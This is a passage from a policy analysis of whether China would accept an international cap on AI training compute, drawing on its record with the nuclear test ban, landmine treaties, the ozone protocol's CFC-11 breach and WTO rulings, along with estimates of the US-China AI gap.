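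Many non-nuclear states felt cheated by China's testing, particularly after France announced its own new series in June 1995. Iran's ambassador remarked that the nuclear powers had held back from testing more because they wanted to secure the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than because of their moratoriums. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that deplored nuclear testing and called for an immediate halt. China voted against it. After France finished its series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

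This pressure was real but limited. Lewis points out that most states voted against the December resolution, abstained or stayed away. France attracted more anger than China did, perhaps because its tests in the South Pacific looked colonial. The State Department expected only a stock reply to its own protests and recommended making them largely for consistency. China kept testing, and censure does not seem to have made it cancel any planned test, except possibly the explosion that some analysts think it called off in autumn 1995 to protect Japanese aid.

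### Image or interest?

Johnston concluded that social influence led China to sign the test ban, largely by ruling out other explanations. He held that Chinese leaders cared intensely about relative military power, yet the ban left China well behind the United States in warhead design, and nobody was forcing China to take part. He inferred that something other than power had moved China to sign, and the officials he interviewed repeatedly told him that it could not stay out because of its image. But Gallagher recounts that Johnston had earlier predicted, from evidence up to autumn 1995, that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit to a 1996 ban that limited its options.

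The argument by elimination works only if signing did China serious military harm. Lewis argues that it did much less harm than Johnston assumed, because Chinese leaders believed that a few warheads deter an attack no matter how many the enemy has. A government that believes this has little use for ever more refined weapons. China also stood to gain from a ban, since India would find it hard to develop hydrogen bombs without tests. In the cost-benefit inequality, Johnston's explanation requires a large O, the military options given up, and an R, the gain in standing, large enough to outweigh it. Lewis thinks O was small and that S, the security gained from others' restraint, was enough to outweigh it.

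The interviews can't settle whether foreign pressure influenced China's decision to sign. Officials spoke to both Johnston and Lewis about China's image, but played down foreign pressure when asked about it directly. Johnston suspected they did not want to admit China could be pushed, while Lewis thinks they were telling the truth. Zou's published account lists image as one of six reasons for signing.

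Lewis also asks why China signed, when a moratorium on testing alone would have ended most of the criticism without exposing China to inspections. He adds that China risked the whole deal in the last weeks by holding out over the inspection rules, which is odd behavior for a government desperate for approval. Both points have some force, but neither is conclusive. If China had stopped testing but refused to sign, it would still have stood out for rejecting a treaty that nearly everyone wanted.

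The completed test series is by far the best supported of the narrower explanations for the signature, because its schedule appears in documents and public statements from before China signed. Another possible explanation is that China had obtained warhead designs by spying. A committee of the US Congress alleged in 1999 that China had stolen information about the W-88 and other American weapons. China replied that it had mastered miniaturization by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros note that either account would help explain why China's leaders felt secure enough to stop testing. But both accounts come from interested parties, and stolen data is a poor substitute for testing. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that no nation would stockpile a device based on another country's computer codes. There is good evidence that China had finished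 one new warhead of its own, but only weak evidence that theft made further tests unnecessary.

Gallagher reports that China also wanted joint projects with the United States on keeping warheads safe and reliable without explosive testing, and that opposition in Congress ruled them out. The hope of American help may have made the decision easier, but it probably did not determine it. If China's restraint had depended on that help, China would probably have resumed testing, or at least threatened to, when the help failed to arrive.

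After the test ban, governments wanted to negotiate a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China held up the conference in Geneva from 1999 until 2003 by refusing to start these talks unless the United States also agreed to negotiate limits on weapons in space, which would have constrained American missile defenses. Most other states were ready to start, and Johnston had argued that backing out of such talks would badly damage China's reputation. China had stopped making this material years earlier, but some Chinese experts thought that a large American missile shield would require China to have ten times as many warheads, and China wanted to remain able to build them.

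Defenders of the social influence explanation can fairly answer that the United States shared the blame, so China never stood alone. But this implies that concern for its image constrains China only under rather demanding conditions. On this evidence, that concern probably helps explain why China signed a formal treaty in September 1996, on time and among the first to do so, but it isn't needed to explain why the tests stopped that year.

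### Signed but not ratified

After the US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, China responded by withholding data from the treaty's international monitoring network, and it has since promised to ratify once the United States does. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including China, the United States, India and Pakistan, have ratified it, so nobody can yet demand an on-site inspection. China has therefore received much of the credit for joining without having to accept these inspections, the part of the treaty that worried it most.

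China has still gone thirty years without a confirmed nuclear test, even though its reasons to test soon multiplied. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. Gallagher sees China's restraint through these years as a sign that it keeps commitments when circumstances turn against them. This is better evidence than the signature itself, because by then China was passing up tests that might have been useful. But self-interest could also explain the restraint, since a Chinese test would have given the United States and India an excuse to resume their own.

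In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which muffles a test's seismic signal, for instance by setting off the device inside a large underground cavity. China denied the charge. Batool (2026) reports in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the organization that runs the monitoring network said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Batool, an analyst in Islamabad, notes that the accusation came days after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired. She suggests it could serve to draw China into talks or prepare the public for new American tests.

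Motives don't show whether the charge is true. The network is sensitive enough that 20 of its stations detected North Korea's small first test in 2006, when the network was only about 60 percent complete. But it cannot rule out every explosion. The table simplifies a 2002 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Lewis reproduces. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

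| Size of explosion | Could a state hide it? | What the test could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ton | Probably | Some safety checks and work on very small fission weapons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Probably | Checks on simple fission designs |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | In some circumstances | Proof of small compact weapons; part of the work on a hydrogen bomb's first stage |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Full tests of some first stages |
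| Over 20 kilotons | No | Full development of new hydrogen bombs |

The monitors' finding therefore makes a sizable test in 2020 very unlikely but does not rule out a tiny one. The Academy judged that tests small enough for China to hide would not add significantly to its military capability. With modern computers, China could make better use of data from such tests than it could in 2002. Even so, the accusation is too uncertain to count as a breach, and China could have gained much less from secret tests than it gave up by ending full-size ones.

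### Two mine agreements

China has responded differently to two sets of rules for the same weapon, landmines. In 1996 it accepted an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates arms governments consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. A year later it refused the outright ban in the Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa treaty.

The protocol lets armies keep their mines but changes how they make and lay them. Each anti-personnel mine must contain enough metal for a standard detector to find it. Nearly all mines laid outside marked and guarded fields must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that disables the rest. Governments could put off the technical rules for up to nine years, and China took that option when it ratified in 1998. It had to modify or retire older plastic mines that detectors could barely find, but it could spread the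 cost over most of a decade. The Ottawa treaty instead requires members to destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. China had one of the largest stockpiles in the world and shared land borders with 14 countries, several of which it had fought since 1949.

China also had less influence over the terms of the Ottawa treaty than over those of the protocol. The conference that wrote the protocol worked by consensus, so China could hold out for terms it liked. The governments behind the Ottawa treaty had already decided on a ban. They met outside the usual UN forum and allowed decisions by vote, so a reluctant military power could not block or weaken the text.

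Johnston treats the 1996 protocol as a case of social influence, because China gave up some of its objections as it became isolated. That influence was not enough to bring China into the Ottawa treaty. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December 1997, including many developing countries whose opinion China says it values. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out, which must have made the disapproval easier for China to bear. China has since attended the treaty's meetings as an observer and voted for UN resolutions that support its aims, but neither requires it to destroy any mines.

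The two agreements differed in both military value and the size of the audience, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. It does suggest that international standing by itself has a limited effect, since the approval of well over a hundred governments was not enough to make China give up a cheap, old weapon while other major powers kept theirs.

### Restraint by declaration

American officials often say that China has no interest in arms control because, Gallagher argues, they are looking for the American kind, which sets numerical limits on weapons and checks them through detailed inspection. China has historically preferred to declare its intentions, agree on rules of behavior and restrain itself. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades afterward it built far fewer warheads than it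 could afford and stored them separately from their missiles. In 1994 China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

Gallagher traces the difference to ideas about security. American planners focus on what a rival's weapons could do, because intentions can change quickly. Chinese officials put more weight on the overall relationship and on whether the other side means harm, so they learn more from a promise about first use than from a count of missiles. On this view, China signed the test ban because it thought the superpowers were finally accepting its position that a few weapons kept only for retaliation are enough. Gallagher rejects the idea that Chinese officials had learned to think about arms control as Americans do.

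The argument corrects an oversight, since a government can hold back without signing anything. But such restraint is hard to measure and easy to reverse. A promise not to strike first constrains a government little until a war is going badly, and nobody can verify it. China's small arsenal was better evidence of restraint, but it has grown since Gallagher wrote, and no treaty limited that growth. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 warheads by mid-2024.

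China has also changed its declared conditions for arms control. In 1982 it said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would do likewise and join talks on further cuts. Gill and Medeiros note that by 1988 China was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions instead of half. In Gallagher's view, the superpowers had essentially met the 1982 terms by the mid-1990s. China then stopped testing, as it had said it would, but it has still not joined three-way talks on reductions.

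If Gallagher is right about China's preferences, China would find a compute cap unfamiliar and unwelcome because it is a numerical limit that inspectors check. A pledge about how to use powerful AI models would suit Chinese practice better, but it would leave both countries free to train them.

The test ban is the deepest of these commitments. It ended nuclear tests that China's weapons scientists wanted to continue, and China appears to have complied, but on a schedule that its leaders had approved ten years earlier. The mine protocol was shallower, and the no-first-use pledge did not limit the size of the arsenal. None of these commitments capped a technology central to the civilian economy. Landmines have no civilian use, and nuclear explosions had only a speculative one, which China traded away in June 1996. The Chemical Weapons Convention brought inspectors into ordinary factories but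 did not cap the chemical industry's growth. The economic cost, E in the inequality, was close to zero for the test ban and the mine protocol, but it could be the largest term under a compute cap.

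## The economic cost of a cap, and past treaties that reached Chinese industry

China's government expects AI to raise growth in nearly every part of the economy. But most of its plans are about using AI, and a compute cap limits training. E, the economic cost in the inequality, depends on how much companies could keep gaining from AI if nobody could train larger models.

### AI in China's economic plans

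In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued guidelines for "AI+", an initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The cabinet wants the adoption rate for new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants the AI economy to be a major source of growth by 2030.

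Most of the measures concern the use of AI in areas such as crop breeding, factory design, medical diagnosis, elderly care and government paperwork. A related plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialized models for each industry. A few models could serve many factories, so this plan does not obviously require larger training runs.

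Other measures are harder to reconcile with a cap. The State Council also asks for more capable basic models, better AI chips and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the national economic plan for 2026 to 2030, has the same mixture. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists many uses for AI in industry and public services. It also includes a promise to explore "pathways towards general AI", meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. The plan includes only feasibility studies for the largest clusters, which is more cautious than the State Council's wording in August 2025. Officials may not have decided how large the clusters should be.

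According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan pledges "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. The closest phrase in the plan's translation applies to a list of bottlenecks, including chips and basic software. A treaty that limited chip production would therefore obstruct one of the government's most urgent industrial goals, even if every existing AI model stayed in use.

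All this is hard to value because the plan's table of main indicators has no figure for AI alone. The closest indicator is the output of the "core industries of the digital economy", which the government expects to grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. China's GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025. In an economy of that size, a 10.5 percent share would be about 14.7 trillion yuan a year, and the extra two percentage points would add about 2.8 trillion yuan, or roughly $400 billion.

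That $400 billion gives a sense of scale but is neither a minimum nor a maximum for E. It includes growth in industries that would need no frontier models, and it leaves out what farms, hospitals and ordinary factories might gain from AI. The plan labels the target "anticipatory", unlike its binding targets for grain capacity and air quality, so a cap that slowed the digital industries would not by itself break a binding target. China's leaders would still be reluctant to slow those industries. The plan describes weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population, and it calls for labor productivity to grow faster than GDP.

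### Training a model and using one

The argument that a cap would cost China little has three premises: most of the growth China hopes for comes from using AI, companies can get that growth with models that already exist or that fit under the cap, and the cap does not restrict use. If all three are true, E is small.

The official plans support the claim about use, though they show only what officials want, not where growth will come from. Spending on training is also a poor guide to what a cap would cost. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, mention that DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for less than $6 million, and that large American and Chinese technology companies added the model to their services within weeks. Even if the full development cost was many times higher, the users' gains could be far larger, and they would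 lose such gains if a cap banned the next model like it.

The claim that existing models are enough is the weakest premise. A business will adopt an AI agent only if it does the job reliably, and better models can do more jobs. Suppose an agent is worth 100 yuan a year to each of 100 possible users. If 70 of them have one, the total benefit is 7,000 yuan a year. If 90 have one three years later, and a cap has frozen the agents' quality, the benefit is 9,000 yuan a year.

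Without the cap, better models might have raised the value to each user by 5 percent a year. The 90 users would then gain about 10,400 yuan, so the cap would cost about 1,400 yuan. If the value had risen by 20 percent a year instead, they would gain about 15,600 yuan, and the cap would cost about 6,600. Adoption is the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how China could meet its adoption targets under a cap and still lose most of the growth it hoped for.

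A cap would also cost more the longer it lasted. Adoption can't go above 100 percent, and China wants to pass 90 percent by 2030. After that, most further growth would have to come from more intensive use or better models. Use could keep intensifying for years, because a company that has installed an agent may take a long time to reorganize its work around it. So a two-year cap would probably be fairly cheap, but a cap would not be cheap if it lasted decades, as Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

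Better algorithms would lower E, because models would keep improving under a fixed ceiling. But if governments then tightened the ceiling or restricted research to keep the cap effective, they would block China's pursuit of more efficient training methods, which both the State Council's guidelines and the Five-Year Plan call for. Keeping a cap effective for a long time would therefore make it expensive for China.

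A cap would affect the use of AI to some extent, because companies train and run models on much the same chips and inspectors can't watch one activity and ignore the other. For example, a hospital group or provincial government that ran its own models on more than 16 H100s would fall under the 2025 draft's rules on registration and monitoring. China is also building a national network to share computing power between regions, and under the draft anyone who moved chips between sites would need approval. These rules would add delay and paperwork without stopping ordinary use. A limit on making chips would be more serious, because hundreds of millions of people using agents would need a great deal of computing power.

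The cost therefore depends heavily on the design of the limit:

| Design | What Chinese companies could still do | Likely economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling above the largest current training runs | Everything they do now | None at first, then rising as developers reach the ceiling |
| Ceiling at about the size of current Chinese runs, with research unrestricted | Train models of that size with better algorithms | Low at first, then moderate |
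| The ceilings in the 2025 draft | Use existing models and train much smaller ones | High, and rising as existing models go out of date |
| The same ceilings with limits on research or chip production | Use existing models, with less room to expand | Highest |

The ratings in the last column are judgments, since nobody has measured these costs for China. They suggest that Beijing could accept a cap near the top of the table without giving up the AI+ initiative, but that stricter caps would require it to abandon parts of its published plans.

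### Closing China's CFC plants

China has once before accepted a treaty that shut down a growing civilian industry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. According to the World Bank (2014), China's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, and by then China was the world's largest producer and consumer. Production was becoming more profitable, and the alternatives could not yet compete.

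The protocol gave developing countries 10 to 15 more years than industrialized countries to phase out each chemical, and industrialized countries paid into a Multilateral Fund to help them do it (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). China joined the protocol in 1991, the year after the members agreed in London to create the fund, and became the fund's largest recipient.

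Three World Bank projects, approved between 1993 and 1995, paid individual companies to stop using the chemicals. This was slow and expensive, and it gave the government no control over national output. A fourth project, which ran from 1997 to 2013, dealt with whole industries. Each year companies submitted bids stating how much they would cut and what it would cost, and those with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts. The project paid according to results and verified that companies had dismantled their old equipment.

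The Multilateral Fund gave $440 million for this project. Around 1999, its managers approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC plants over ten years, according to the environmental news service edie. The UN Environment Programme's press release *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) reports that they promised up to $380 million more that year to end production by 2030 of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total.

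The Chinese government also gave each producer a quota, banned new capacity before the treaty required a freeze, and concentrated production in about 50 companies that inspectors could visit often. It closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. The World Bank lists an "accelerated phase-out" of CFCs among the activities that the project financed. Since China was paid to finish early, the early date is weak evidence that its officials had come to care about the ozone layer for its own sake.

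### CFC-11 returns

In May 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make the bubbles in insulating foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year since 2013, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but they should have leaked less each year, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

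The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent undercover investigators to China, where they found 18 companies using or selling CFC-11 for foam. Yang describes why, according to the group, manufacturers had gone back to the banned chemical. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. From 2013 it also began the next stage of the treaty, phasing out the HCFC that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. The price of the HCFC rose, and small manufacturers could save money by secretly returning to CFC-11.

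Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced about half of the worldwide increase to eastern China. They measured CFC-11 at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which polluted air from eastern China sometimes reaches. They then used computer models of the wind to work out where the air had been and estimate how much gas each region had released. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 metric tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

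The table gives later estimates of total emissions from NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, in metric tons a year.

| Period | Worldwide | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (worldwide figure includes 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Production must have been much larger than emissions, because foam traps most of the gas and releases it slowly. NOAA estimates that products in eastern China held about 75,000 metric tons (range 46,000 to 112,000) more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the worldwide increase in emissions, partly because large areas have no suitable monitoring stations.

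### Denial, inspections and decline

The Chinese government at first rejected the campaign group's findings. At a July 2018 meeting of the protocol's members, its representative called them baseless accusations and objected to how the group had collected its evidence. The delegation also said officials had followed up on 19 named companies, had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, and were still investigating or testing the others. Weeks later, the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the *Guardian* that officials had found one company using CFC-11 and two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning provinces, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

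From August to October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies nationwide. They found CFC-11 in materials at ten of them and closed two illegal production sites that held 29.9 metric tons. In November China told the other members that its monitoring system was extremely weak. Yang, who attended the July meeting, credits the government with not using the remaining scientific uncertainty as an excuse. But in May 2019, a week after Rigby and colleagues published their study, an official said that China had found no large-scale illegal use, according to Cooling Post's *China refutes CFC11 emission claims*. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, gives the industry association's argument that, by its calculation, manufacturers had bought enough legal chemicals to account for all the foam they made.

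Despite these denials, the government tightened enforcement. It ran a second national inspection campaign from June to August 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to people who reported illegal production. It had also told six agencies to develop laboratory tests for the banned chemicals. Penalties were modest at first. In China's first prosecution, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports, a company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and lost 1.4 million yuan in profits, about $300,000 in all. The government raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

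Emissions fell quickly, according to measurements from the same two stations reported in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021). By 2019 emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 metric tons a year below their 2014–2017 average, and lower than before the violation began. The fall accounted for about 60 percent of the worldwide decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. NOAA concludes that the world avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

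The inspections probably don't explain all of this. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017–2018, and the first national campaign began only in August 2018. Some producers may have stopped earlier because they heard officials were looking, or for reasons no outsider has established.

The amounts that officials seized are also too small to match the atmospheric evidence. From 2010 to mid-2018 they seized and destroyed 84 metric tons of CFC-11 in 14 cases, and they found another 29.9 tons later in 2018. The total of about 114 tons in nearly nine years is less than 2 percent of the extra gas that eastern China released in a single year. Yang notes that all three production sites found in the campaigns were small and hidden, and takes this as a sign that CFC production had not widely resumed. The atmospheric data make that hard to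 accept. Inspectors more likely missed most of the producers or arrived after they had closed.

Foreign scientists and campaigners have continued to find problems. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region released about 7,600 metric tons a year of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFCs, more than a decade after the phase-out of uses that let it escape into the air. Factories may still legally use it to make other chemicals, so the emissions do not prove a treaty breach. Since 2022 scientists have also detected unexpected amounts of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. When the United States proposed a formal decision on it in 2024, China submitted its own draft, and the treaty's members negotiated a compromise.

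### What the ozone case shows about motives

The instrumental reading explains most of the phase-out. China joined once other countries had agreed to pay, and it received the largest share of the money, but only as it delivered results. A damaged ozone layer would also have harmed its own population. In the inequality, K was large, the payments reduced E, and S was positive.

Social influence is a more plausible explanation for the response in 2018. No member imposed a penalty on China, and the protocol's institutions never formally held it responsible. Yet the government began its national campaign within weeks of public criticism, sent senior officials to international meetings and invited the Environmental Investigation Agency to Chinese events after denouncing its report. Samoa, which could not punish China, complained that violations by large producers would waste the efforts of small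 island states. At the same meeting, Japan warned that it might find it hard to keep supporting the fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. China therefore faced financial pressure as well as disapproval, as it had during the Japanese aid freeze of 1995.

There is also a little evidence that Chinese officials wanted to comply for their own reasons. They had found 14 cases involving CFC-11 before the second half of 2018, mostly without foreign pressure. But a government strongly committed to the ban would probably have monitored the gas in its own air. China had not, and foreign scientists had to tell it what was happening.

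Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, and that Communist Party officials would make sure companies did not obey it. The CFC-11 episode gives that prediction only limited support. China became the main known source of a serious breach, and its government resisted the evidence. But there is no good evidence that national leaders ordered or protected the illegal production, and they eventually acted against it. The episode better fits the danger of a government that broadly means to keep a treaty but does not look very hard for companies breaking it.

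The condition for cheating applies to companies as well as governments. A small foam manufacturer in Shandong could make a real saving, was unlikely to be caught and risked only a modest fine. Regulators had not expected anyone to return to CFC-11, so they had no procedures or equipment for finding it in blended chemicals. A small AI company would face similar incentives if inspectors watched only the largest laboratories. Atmospheric measurements eventually revealed the CFC-11, about five years after emissions began to rise. An AI training run leaves no chemical trace that foreign stations can measure, and it could be over in months.

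### World Trade Organization rulings

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also reaches deep into Chinese industry, because its rules cover subsidies, tariffs and the treatment of foreign companies. If its judges find that a member has broken the rules, that member is supposed to change its policy. If it does not, the country that complained can ask for permission to raise tariffs in response.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. This view is common in Washington, but they support it with only one example, the decline of the American telecommunications company Lucent. China's record in individual disputes is more mixed.

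The dispute over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, reflects better on China than most. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO in 2012 about Chinese limits on exports. The WTO ruled against China in 2014, and China abolished its export quotas and duties in the first half of 2015. China gave up little by complying, because prices had fallen far below their 2011 peak and the government still controlled how much its mines produced. It has since introduced new export licenses on security grounds, so the ruling changed the legal form of its export controls more than the government's desire for them.

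China complied less well after a dispute over payment cards. In 2012 the WTO found that China had discriminated against foreign companies in favor of its own network, UnionPay. American Express, the first foreign network to win approval, did not start processing domestic payments in yuan until 2020. By then Chinese consumers were used to paying by phone through Alipay and WeChat, so a foreign card network was much less of a threat.

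Both disputes are easier to explain by interest than by socialization. China changed its rules when the WTO ruled against it, which is more than its harshest critics allow, but it did so slowly enough to protect its own industry. It may value its reputation for obeying rulings, but keeping that reputation has not required it to give up much market share.

Delay of this kind would be far more damaging under a compute cap. WTO judges generally tell a member to change its policy but do not make it pay for past harm, so a country can keep an illegal trade barrier for several years and lose little when it removes it. A developer could finish a banned training run and copy the model before any panel reached a decision. An AI treaty would therefore need to stop runs before they finished, which is one reason the 2025 draft lets inspectors refuse them in advance.

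### Substitutes and compensation

The ozone treaty was affordable partly because manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and Chinese companies went on making foam and air conditioners after the CFC plants closed. Western companies that had invested in new chemicals also gained from a ban on the old ones. Under a compute cap, the substitutes would be existing models and smaller new ones. These might be nearly as good for simple jobs such as sorting documents, but they would be much worse for scientific research or long, complicated tasks, where people most want better models.

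The ban on CFC-11 seemed secure for several years, but the chemical returned when its substitutes, HCFCs, rose in price and stopped being competitive. A cap on frontier AI could weaken in the same way. Companies might accept it easily while models under the ceiling were nearly as good as anything else they could build, then become more tempted to cheat as better chips and algorithms widened the gap. Good compliance in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty would last.

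Compensation would also be harder. The largest ozone project cost $440 million over 16 years. If a strict cap cost China 1 percent of the $400 billion a year estimated above for growth in its digital industries, it would lose $4 billion a year, and each year's loss would be about nine times the entire ozone grant. The true cost could be lower or much higher. The ozone fund paid mainly for identifiable changes, such as closing a plant or replacing equipment. An AI fund would have to pay for models that were never built, and negotiators would have no obvious way to agree on what those models would have been worth.

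The rich countries that paid for China's phase-out also had no reason to fear Chinese refrigerators made without CFCs. Under a cap, the United States would be compensating its main rival in AI, and a large payment could help China's chip industry or armed forces. Washington also couldn't easily offer China the extra 10 to 15 years it received under the ozone treaty, because a country that stops training AI models late might gain a decisive lead, while one that phases out CFCs late gains only a little money.

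Payment in kind might be more practical. For example, the United States could relax some of its chip controls and supply chips for running existing models in monitored data centers. That would help China meet its adoption targets while the cap limited training. As with the ozone grants, deliveries could continue only while inspectors confirmed that China was complying. But the same chips can also train models, and if China left the treaty it would keep the ones it had already received unless the other members could disable or recover them.

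## Whether a cap would hold China back or slow its rival

A cap that was expensive for Chinese companies might still appeal to Beijing if it cost American companies more. In the inequality, this falls under P, the loss of relative position, but analysts disagree on whether China would lose any. Some think a cap would hold back the United States while China caught up, and others think it would keep China in second place.

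### The case that a cap favors China

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants arms control for AI because it expects to come out ahead. Their argument needs four premises:

- China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them.
- A limit would slow the leader more than the follower.
- The United States would mostly obey, because the rule of law there stands behind treaties.
- The Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not obey.

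China would gain from almost any limit that the United States obeyed and China did not. If both countries obeyed, China would gain only from limits that slowed American developers more than Chinese ones, and not all limits would do so.

American companies would probably obey a cap, although the United States did exceed the Washington Naval Treaty's limits with two aircraft carriers. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would not, citing the Soviet Union and Germany after the First World War. Germany is a poor comparison because the victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on it, which gave it a strong reason to evade the terms. The Soviet Union is a better one because it negotiated its own terms with a rival, but neither case involves China. China's record on the test ban and the ozone treaty includes careless enforcement but no proven order from national leaders to cheat. A secret training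 program would also need a lot of chips, and China has few to spare.

Dodge and Hochberg also warn that American treaties with Moscow limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while a rival willing to cheat could go on learning. This is a real danger for AI, because developers learn how to build large models partly by training them.

### The case that a cap freezes an American lead

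The opposite argument also starts from the fact that China is behind. It holds only if a cap would preserve the American lead, China would otherwise expect to narrow that lead, and Chinese leaders won't sign an agreement that keeps China in an inferior position.

Nuclear diplomacy offers the best evidence about what Chinese leaders will sign. Meier and Staack (2022) write in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* that China long criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, arguing that the superpowers were using it to stop China and others from fully developing their arsenals. They add that China is not ready to accept limits on its own arms unless the United States accepts similar ones. Beijing could easily make the same complaint about a compute cap that left American companies ahead.

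But China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, even though its terms were no fairer than before. By then China was one of the five recognized nuclear powers, so the unequal terms favored it. A worldwide cap on AI could put it in a similar position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap on every country would therefore protect China's lead over the rest of the world, though it would also preserve the American lead over China.

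The claim that a cap would hold China back depends on the premise that China would otherwise catch up with the United States. If the American lead would grow without an agreement, China would gain by freezing it now.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, found that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time.

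The count of owners leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the owned chips were the other two-thirds, adding the smuggled ones would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent. China's chips are also less concentrated. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

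The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, on an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

More recent figures conflict. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. In December, the best American model scored 65 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models taken the lead again?") that the company had revised its index in late October. The revision added real software engineering,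 scientific tasks and more unpublished questions, and the same Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth.

The lower ranking may mean that older tests understated the gap, so it does not show that Chinese models got worse or that the gap suddenly widened. When two models both score near the top of an easy test, their scores differ little even if one is much better at harder work. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer because it tests whether a model can work alone on long, difficult tasks.

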